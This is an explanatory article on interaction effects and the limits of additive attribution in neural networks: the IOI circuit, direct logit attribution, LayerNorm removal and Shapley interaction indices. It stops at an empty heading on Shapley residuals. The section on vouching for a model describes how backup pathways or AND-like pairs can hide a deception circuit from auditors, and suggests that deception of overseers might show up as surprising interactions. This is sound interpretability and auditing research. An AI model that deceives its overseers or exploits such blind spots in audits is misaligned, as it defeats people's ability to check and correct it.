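# Interaction effects and the limits of additive attribution in neural networks

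## What does it mean for parts of a network to interact?

Two parts of a neural network interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the state of the other. Researchers commonly explain a network by measuring how much each part affects its behaviour, which MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris call *attribution* in a post on work mostly done at the AI safety group Redwood Research. This gives one number per part. *Additive attribution* treats the combined effect of several parts as the sum of their numbers, so if one part scores 0.3 and another 0.2, removing both should have an effect of 0.5. Interactions between the parts make the actual effect differ from this sum.

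Most of the networks discussed here are *transformers*, the design used in current language models. A transformer receives text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces such outputs.

### Components that add to a shared stream

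A transformer carries a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the *residual stream*. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Heads and MLPs alike take the stream as input and add their result back to it. After layer $\ell$ the stream is therefore a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

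$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each attention term is itself a sum over that layer's heads. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that serves as the field's main test animal, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. A *component* is any part that an experimenter scores as a unit: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a feature (a learned direction in the stream that stands for some concept).

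Each component computes its term in the formula from what earlier components left in the stream, and the computation is nonlinear. Removing a head in layer 5 therefore also changes the terms from later layers. The effects of removing components need not add, even though their vectors add in the stream, so the terms can't simply be read as each component's share.

### A task to measure on

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct ending is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John". They named the task *indirect object identification* (IOI), and it has been the standard example since.

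Their main measure is the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type it averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words can also follow. The logit difference ignores those other words, which is convenient for studying how the model chooses between the names.

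To test whether a head matters, researchers remove it and measure how the logit difference changes. This removal, called *ablation*, requires replacing the head's output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserved the information such sentences share while removing information about which name occurs twice.

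Another option is to replace the head's output with its output on one specific other input. This requires a *clean* prompt that produces the behaviour and a matched *corrupted* prompt that does not. The resulting attribution applies only to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corruption decides what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with variants of the IOI sentence. If the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, the answer flips to "John", but a name still occurs twice, so a component that only registers the presence of a repeated name looks irrelevant. Using three different names in the corrupted prompt reveals that component.

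Wang and colleagues identified a *circuit* of 26 heads, a subset of the network that is responsible for the behaviour. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect, by different routes, that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

One test of such an explanation is *faithfulness*, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. With all heads outside the circuit ablated and the MLPs left intact, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, which is 87% of the original performance. Papers use different formulas for faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales the score so that 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with everything ablated, so percentages from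 the two definitions are not directly comparable.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either one is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful alone but is only half of the mechanism. They therefore add a further criterion, *completeness*, which requires the isolated circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their circuit, the best known in the field, has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, of which they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a greedy search, which built up $K$ head by head to make the gap as large as possible, found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original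 logit difference, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

(*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" for something narrower, namely how much performance remains after one ablates the circuit itself, ideally none. That amounts to the single case where $K$ is the whole circuit. It would catch the parallel twin but could miss a substitute for just a few heads.)

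### Interaction between two parts

Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are working. For parts A and B, the *interaction* is

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction between A and B is $[v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(\emptyset)]$, the effect of A with B present minus the effect of A with B absent. It is zero exactly when A's effect is the same with or without B.

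Three toy circuits illustrate interaction. Each has two parts that can be on (1) or off (0), and each outputs 1 when both parts are on. An AND circuit needs both parts to output 1, an OR circuit needs at least one, and a plain sum adds 0.5 for each part that is on.

| Circuit | Output with neither, one, both | Cost of removing one part | Gain from adding one part to nothing | Interaction | Cross-interaction |
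|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of halves | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing parts one at a time gives each AND part a score of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. It gives each OR part a score of 0, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Adding parts to an empty circuit produces the opposite errors. This is the root of the difference between noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching. The two experiments agree only for the sum, and the interaction is the amount by which they disagree. Shapley values, a popular compromise, average the two results, but they cannot distinguish the three circuits because every part scores 0.5 in all of them.

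In an XOR circuit, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two parts is on, even the sign of a part's effect depends on the other part. Switching A on raises the output if B is off and lowers it if B is on.

These patterns appear in trained models. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads from the IOI circuit and scored each of the 45 pairs separately for synergy (AND-like behaviour) and redundancy (OR-like behaviour). Induction heads paired with S-inhibition heads were the most synergistic, averaging 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. This fits the account above, in which one group supplies what the other uses. Duplicate-token heads paired with induction heads were the most redundant, at 0.226 with no synergy. These two groups detect the same repetition by different routes. Three heads, including two name movers (the heads that write the answer),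 had almost no effect when ablated singly but contributed through pairs.

### Interaction among many parts

Pairs are not the end of it. In a three-part AND circuit, any two parts without the third produce nothing, so starting from an empty circuit every pair has an interaction of zero, and the whole output belongs to the triple. The general definition assigns a term to every set $T$ of parts:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R), \qquad v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

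The formula on the left is the output of $T$ minus everything its smaller subsets already account for. The formula on the right shows that the terms add up to the exact output for any combination of parts. For the OR circuit, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, because each part alone would give the full output and the pair term cancels the double counting.

Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call its coefficients Harsanyi dividends. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) treats these coefficients as importance scores for sets of inputs. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives a recursive rule that is perhaps the easiest way to think about them. The term for a set enlarged by part $i$ equals the original set's term with $i$ present minus its term with $i$ absent. So the term for three parts is the change in the interaction between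 two of them when the third is added.

The number of terms needed depends partly on which kinds of terms are allowed. The OR circuit above takes three terms because each term is in effect an AND, which contributes only when all its members are present. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which applies the transform to language models with parts of the input masked, also allows OR terms, so a single term is enough to describe the OR circuit.

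With $n$ parts, there are $2^n - 1$ terms besides the constant $v(\emptyset)$, and an additive account keeps only $n$ of them. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it keeps 26 of 67,108,863 terms. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about $2 \times 10^{43}$ terms, including 10,296 for pairs alone. As MacLeod and colleagues write, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!"

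The additive assumption can be fine, because having many possible interaction terms doesn't make most of them large, and sometimes they are negligible. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, fitted an additive model to the effects of interventions on refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model. After a calibration step, the additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on interventions held out from the fit, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement. The same procedure needed an interaction term on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Measuring the single parts more carefully cannot help in such a case, because if the effect of A depends on B, one number for A cannot represent that dependence.

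### Two sign conventions

Researchers who ablate components tend to think in terms of damage instead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the *cross-interaction* (xINT) of two components as the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each. For a pair, this is the interaction with its sign reversed, as the last column of the table shows. AND gives −1 because removing either part already does all the damage. OR gives +1 because the damage appears only when both parts are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an OR-like group of eleven IOI heads, where joint removal lowered the logit difference by 1.30 and the reductions from single removals added up to only 0.67. Below, "interaction" is always positive for AND, and "cross-interaction" is always positive for OR. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also uses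 the sign that is positive for AND in its *mediated interaction*, which compares one component with the entire rest of the network.

The everyday words for interactions are less reliable than the signs. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) computes joint damage minus summed damage for attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, and labels negative values "redundancy". But two parts that back each other up would give a positive value, and the AND row has a negative one. The paper's value of −1.806 for one model, AlphaMed-8B, fits a chain in which one part depends on the other at least as well as it fits overlap, and it is a single unreplicated measurement.

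With more than two parts, the interaction between a pair also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Cross-interactions start from the intact model and remove parts, whereas Möbius terms start with no parts and add them. In the three-part AND circuit, the Möbius term for A and B is 0. But removing both from the intact circuit causes damage of 1, while the damages from removing each alone sum to 2, so the cross-interaction is −1. Both values are correct, because a pair's cross-interaction in the intact model is, in general, minus the sum of the Möbius terms of every set that contains both parts. A description of the interaction between two heads is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the other parts.

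### Why it matters to someone who must vouch for a model

Interactions can mislead an auditor who has to certify that a model no longer has some dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that concludes the circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone, when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal. This is the OR row of the table. In the AND row, a harmful behaviour needs two components at once, so an auditor who activates them one at a time sees no effect from either.

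MacLeod and colleagues had a related worry about deployment. If the attributions for some inputs are slightly higher or lower on new data than on data that humans have checked, it is hard to say whether that is alarming. An interaction that never appeared on the checked data would be a different kind of change, and they suggest that deliberate deception of an overseer might show up as a surprising interaction between components.

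Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state their coverage by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. This is good advice, but if the scores come from removing parts one at a time, the members of an OR pair score zero and fall outside the 10% that the auditors searched.

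## Which parts of a transformer's output can be added up exactly?

The vectors that a transformer's components add to the residual stream sum exactly. *Direct logit attribution* uses this to score each component by how much its own vector contributes to a logit at the last step of the computation. The scores sum to the logit the model produced.

### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the stream at the final token position is a vector $r$, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The model normalises $r$, then computes the logit of each token $t$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the result with a vector $u_t$ from the *unembedding* matrix. Dot products distribute over sums, so without normalisation, a component that wrote the vector $c$ would contribute exactly $u_t \cdot c$ to the logit of $t$.

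GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(r)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.) Only the division is a problem, because $\sigma(r)$ depends on all the components at once. The usual solution is to run the model, record $\sigma(r)$, and treat it as a constant:

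$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot \left[\gamma \odot (c - \bar c)\right]}{\sigma(r)},$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scores of all components, plus the constant $u_t \cdot \beta$, add up to the logit. For a logit difference, as in the IOI task, one replaces $u_t$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes this as a fixed-scale approximation, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the RMSNorm version to compare attention with MLPs when a model says a word it was told not to say. The sum is exact for the run that produced $\sigma(r)$. But a score only approximates how much the logit would fall without the component, because removing the component would change $\sigma$.

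### The shared scale

For example, suppose one component writes $(3,0)$ to a two-dimensional stream, another writes $(0,4)$, and the normalisation divides by the vector's length. The stream is then $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the normalised vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the output is the first coordinate, 0.6, then holding the length at 5 gives the first component a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0.

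Removing the second component changes the stream to $(3,0)$, which reduces its length to 3 and raises the output to 1. This component therefore lowered the output by 0.4 despite having a score of 0. Removing only the first component reduces the output from 0.6 to 0, which matches its score. The two removal effects, 0.6 and −0.4, sum to 0.2 rather than 0.6. In the notation of the previous section, and taking the output with neither component as 0, the interaction is $0.6 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.4$.

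For a component that is small relative to the stream, a first-order expansion gives the size of the error. Writing $L(r)$ for the output under this simplified normalisation,

$$L(r) - L(r-c) \approx \text{DLA}(c) - L(r)\,\frac{r \cdot c}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The correction is the output times the share of the stream that $c$ supplies along the stream's own direction. A head that supplies 1% of the stream in that sense shrinks every logit by about 1% through the scale, in addition to what its own vector contributes. These shares sum to 1 over all the components, so the first-order removal effects sum to zero, while the direct scores sum to $L(r)$. The removal effects cancel because shrinking every component by the same small percentage leaves the normalised vector unchanged. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove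 a general version, in which a small change in the length of the final vector has no first-order effect on the loss.

Trained models contain neurons much like the $(0,4)$ component. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model that has unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Increasing its activation sharply raised the LayerNorm scale, which shrank all the logits towards each other and made the model less confident, mostly without reordering the tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced how these *entropy neurons* work. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

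Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free to respond and once with it held constant. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases holding the scale constant removed most of the effect. Direct logit attribution always holds the scale constant, so it misses these neurons' main effect. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

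Taking the difference between two logits removes anything added equally to every logit, but a change of scale still multiplies the difference. This changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so the sign still shows which of the two tokens ranks higher.

### Direct and indirect effects

Even a perfect treatment of the scale would account only for a component's *direct effect*, which is how much the output changes when you subtract the component's vector from the final stream and leave every other vector unchanged. Its *indirect effect* comes through later components, which take its output as input and compute something different without it. In the IOI circuit, the direct effect of writing "Mary" is attributed to the name movers. An S-inhibition head only changes where the name movers attend, so its direct effect can be near zero even if the model fails without it.

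The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that even a network with no residual stream can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. So being able to write the final state as a sum does not by itself guarantee anything about the effects of interventions.

Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that cancellation can give a direct score the opposite sign to the head's true effect. A head may also write something that favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it, in which case no linear reading of the head's output would reveal its role. According to the paper, a learned linear map could in principle correct the attention problem but fundamentally cannot correct the MLP problem.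 This seems slightly too optimistic about the linear map, which works only as long as removing a head doesn't change where later heads attend.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components do "memory management", clearing space in the stream by writing the negative of what earlier components wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream, and described it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remains in the stream $a$ at a later point using the projection ratio $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$, which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction.

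For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio was about 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream that supplies the content those heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads receiving L0H2's output.

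This makes the direct scores misleading. Over the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples, L0H2's score and the erasure's combined score correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. The scores still sum correctly, but if L0H2 scores 1 and the erasure scores −0.61, the −0.61 exists only because L0H2 wrote something to erase. It is entirely an interaction, but direct attribution assigns it to the erasing heads alone.

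Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which L0H2 would appear important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model gave "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top" and L0H2 had a sizeable score in favour of "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, the score hardly changed. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with high direct scores. L0H2 evidently pushed the output towards "bottom" regardless of the text, and later heads removed most of this effect.

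The paper recommends testing across prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push of this kind averages out, and checking direct scores against activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. Both checks are easy enough that there is little reason to skip them. It is less clear how often skipping them would mislead someone, because the study covers one head in one small model and its four prompts were built around tokens that the head's output already favoured.

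Cancellation is very common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) computed direct scores for individual MLP neurons and attention channels (the single dimensions of a head's output) in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the main model studied, which has GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 of the 46,080 units were enough to reach 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the total of their absolute values. Most of the cancellation did not reflect support for a rival answer, and Oskin attributes it to the layers reorganising the residual stream. A fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds.

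Oskin also compared the scores with actual removals. If direct scores predicted the effect of removal, deleting the top-scoring units should lower the target logit by the sum of their scores. Removing the top 4, 16 and 64 units lowered it by only 42%, 50% and 47% of that sum. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for the removed ones. But removal also shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then inflates the logits, so this rescaling may explain some of the shortfall. On the original GPT-2, the ratio of the actual drop to the predicted drop was negative, and Oskin recommends measuring the target logit's margin over the strongest competing token instead.

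Direct scores are also biased toward late layers, which are closer to the output. In the main model, units in the later half had about twice the direct contribution of those in the earlier half. But removing the top 16 units from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% for the earlier half.

### Taking the normalisation out

These results leave two possible causes of the gap between direct scores and interventions: the shared scale and the computation in later components. Building a model without the scale can separate them. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small. This is a stronger intervention than direct attribution's frozen scale, which uses each token's own recorded value. Replacing every layer at once broke the model beyond recovery, but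 replacing them gradually while continuing to train worked and raised the loss by about 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that this increase is comparable to the effect of shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They removed one normalisation at a time, starting with those before the MLPs and ending with the final one, and added a training penalty to keep the stream's scale similar across tokens. Kanavalau and colleagues later removed all the normalisations by slowly fading them out together. The table gives the loss (lower is better) on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for fine-tuning.

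| Model | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed, Baroni and colleagues | LayerNorm removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. This is roughly right for average loss on familiar text, but removing LayerNorm also made their models overconfident. On the Pile, a broader text collection, a tiny number of sequences drove the XL model's mean loss to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons lost all their effect, as expected if they work through LayerNorm's scale.

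They then measured how far direct logit attribution was from the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect in the original model, 58% in a fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, and 0% in the model without it. The 0% is guaranteed by algebra, because nothing nonlinear remains between the final stream and the logits. An error of 49% is large for a method that people often describe as exact. The toy example above would have an error of 40% on the same measure. The 49% figure is for the logit of the correct token, so the error for logit differences could be quite different.

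In the same models, removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of the effect of swapping an activation between two runs. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's inaccuracy. On 480 IOI prompts, with swaps made in the residual stream before each layer, removing it changed the accuracy by an average of −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The effect of a swap in an early layer passes through the attention and MLPs of every later layer, whereas a direct effect skips them all. Most of the relevant nonlinearity is probably in those components, though this is one task on one small model, and fine-tuning may have shifted some of LayerNorm's function onto them.

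For direct attribution, only the final normalisation matters. It is also the hardest to remove, because without it a model can keep lowering its training loss by making its logits larger. Kanavalau and colleagues therefore prefer to keep it and remove only the internal normalisations, which is more stable. But direct attribution on such a model would be just as inexact as before.

When the final normalisation does go, one can prove things about the last step. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a modified GPT-2-scale model for a loss increase of 0.0087. If token $y$ leads token $t$ by a margin $m$, then changing each coordinate of the final stream by at most $\epsilon$ can never reverse their order provided that

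$$m > \epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1,$$

where the right-hand side is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two unembedding vectors. For a circuit that chooses the correct closing quotation mark, Somani used this to certify the decision at $\epsilon = 0.01$ on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The circuit has only three connections, but it is partly constructed, with a short symbolic program in place of a trained attention head. For the closely related task of choosing a closing bracket, an exact circuit extracted from the model needed all 144 heads.

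## What do Shapley values do with an interaction?

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the components involved, whereas direct logit attribution can assign all of it to one component, as it did with the erasing heads in GELU-4L. The Shapley scores add up to the output, but they don't show whether the components work independently, need each other or can replace each other.

### Averaging over orderings

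The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. For a neural network, the players are the parts under study, which can be words of the input or components such as heads. The payoff is $v(S)$, the output with only $S$ working. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the calculation as a random process. Start with no parts, add them one at a time in random order, and credit each part with the change in output when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all orderings:

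$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in $T$ come before $i$. No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: parts that are interchangeable in $v$ get equal values.
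- Dummy: a part that never changes the output gets 0.
- Linearity: if $v$ is the sum of two games, each part's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

Linearity makes it easy to see what happens to interactions. The output is a sum of Möbius terms $I(T)$, so one can treat the terms separately. In any ordering, $I(T)$ enters the output only when the last member of $T$ arrives, and that member gets all of it. Each member is last equally often, so

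$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

The table applies this to the toy circuits, with both parts on.

| Circuit | Term for each part alone | Term for the pair | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Sum of halves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The XOR row can hide a decisive input. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) construct a rule that admits applicants whose score, $g + d - 2gd$, is positive, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2 and is admitted. Yet the Shapley values for her gender and department are both 0, because each raises the score by 1 when the other is unknown and lowers it by 1 when the other is known.

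### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, needs a differentiable model and a baseline input $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as all zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

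For the product $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$. This slope averages 0.5 along the line, so $x_1$ gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does $x_2$. For a smooth OR, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the slope is $1 - \alpha$, which also averages 0.5, so each input gets 0.5 again.

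Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value whenever no input in the function is raised to a power above one, a result that Dhamdhere and colleagues credit to Guillermo Owen. Otherwise the two can differ. For $x_1^2x_2$ at the same point, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds and $x_2$ one third, while the Shapley value still gives each a half. Both methods satisfy efficiency, known in the Integrated Gradients literature as *completeness* (unrelated to the completeness of a circuit). Researchers also use Integrated Gradients to estimate patching effects, as a later section describes.

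### Indices that keep the interactions

An *interaction index* assigns scores to pairs or larger groups of parts as well as to single parts. A pair's interaction depends on which other parts are present, so the index has to average it over these contexts. The main indices differ in how they weight the contexts.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in its general form in 1999, treats a pair of players as a single player in a random ordering and averages the pair's interaction over the possible sets of players before it. The scores for individual players remain the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, so adding the pair scores generally overshoots it.

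The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues restores efficiency. When it is used to score single parts and pairs, each part's score is its effect when nothing else is present. Each pair's score is its own Möbius term plus an equal share of every larger term that contains the pair. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the single and pair scores that best predict $v(S)$ over all subsets, using a weighted least-squares fit that must be exact for the empty and full sets. With single scores only, the same fit gives the ordinary Shapley values.

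*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) introduces Integrated Hessians, the counterpart for differentiable models. The Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so applying Integrated Gradients to it measures how much feature $j$ contributed to that score. All the entries, including those for a feature with itself, sum to the change in output from the baseline.

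Dhamdhere and colleagues compare indices on a function in which each of three parts adds 1 and all three together add another $c$. With $c = 6$, the output is 1 for any one part, 2 for any two and 9 for all three. The last column is the sum of the scores of the parts and pairs present.

| Method | Each part | Each pair | Predicted output with one, two, three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | | | 1, 2, 9 |
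| Shapley value | 3 | | 3, 6, 9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 3, 9, 18 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 0, 3, 9 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67, 4.67, 9 |

No method limited to pairs can get all three outputs right, because the 6 belongs to the triple. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single parts and puts all its error on pairs, while Faith-Shap spreads the error over both. One can also repair the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each pair score from each member's Shapley value. This gives each part 0, the same as Faith-Shap. (Dhamdhere and colleagues state the repaired value as $1 - c/3$, which would be −1 here, but their formula gives $1 - c/6$.)

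Integrated Hessians gives pairs less than the other indices do, because it assigns part of each interaction to individual features. For the product $x_1x_2$, it gives 0.25 to each feature alone and 0.25 to each of the two entries for the pair. It therefore counts half of a pure interaction as what Janizek and colleagues call main effects, although neither input has an effect alone.

The indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. The payoff for a group of two or more is its size minus 0.1 for every pair in it, and smaller groups get nothing. The interaction between two people is +1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each possible number of other people, from zero to nine,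 so its value is exactly 0. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the case with nobody else present and gives +0.1, while Faith-Shap puts under 5% there and gives −0.091.

Tsai and colleagues consider −0.091 the sensible answer, because two people have a slightly negative interaction when added to most groups. This seems right if the aim is to predict the payoffs of typical groups. But Faith-Shap also assigns each person a score of 0.95, which is a poor description of someone who produces nothing alone.

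Majority votes cause a similar problem. In a three-voter majority, any two voters act like an AND if the third votes no (an interaction of +1) and like an OR if the third votes yes (−1). The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, which could easily be mistaken for no interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives every pair a positive score. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) objects that this score stays positive even at voting thresholds where an index that weights all contexts equally is negative.

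*SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the definitions side by side. The axioms can't settle which index is right, because each of these Shapley-based indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. The choice should depend on which states of the network matter. Someone who ablates pairs of heads in an intact model in effect puts all the weight on the context where every other part is present, which none of these indices does.

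On real text, the indices recover structure that single scores miss. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, an early transformer, after training it to classify film reviews. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", both "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores, but the pair scored +0.818. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". A transformer classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

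Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise). Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network. The other indices need only model outputs, but in large numbers. On texts of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 model evaluations to estimate the Faith-Shap pair scores to a set accuracy, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Long prompts require faster methods, which a later section describes.

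### Shapley residuals

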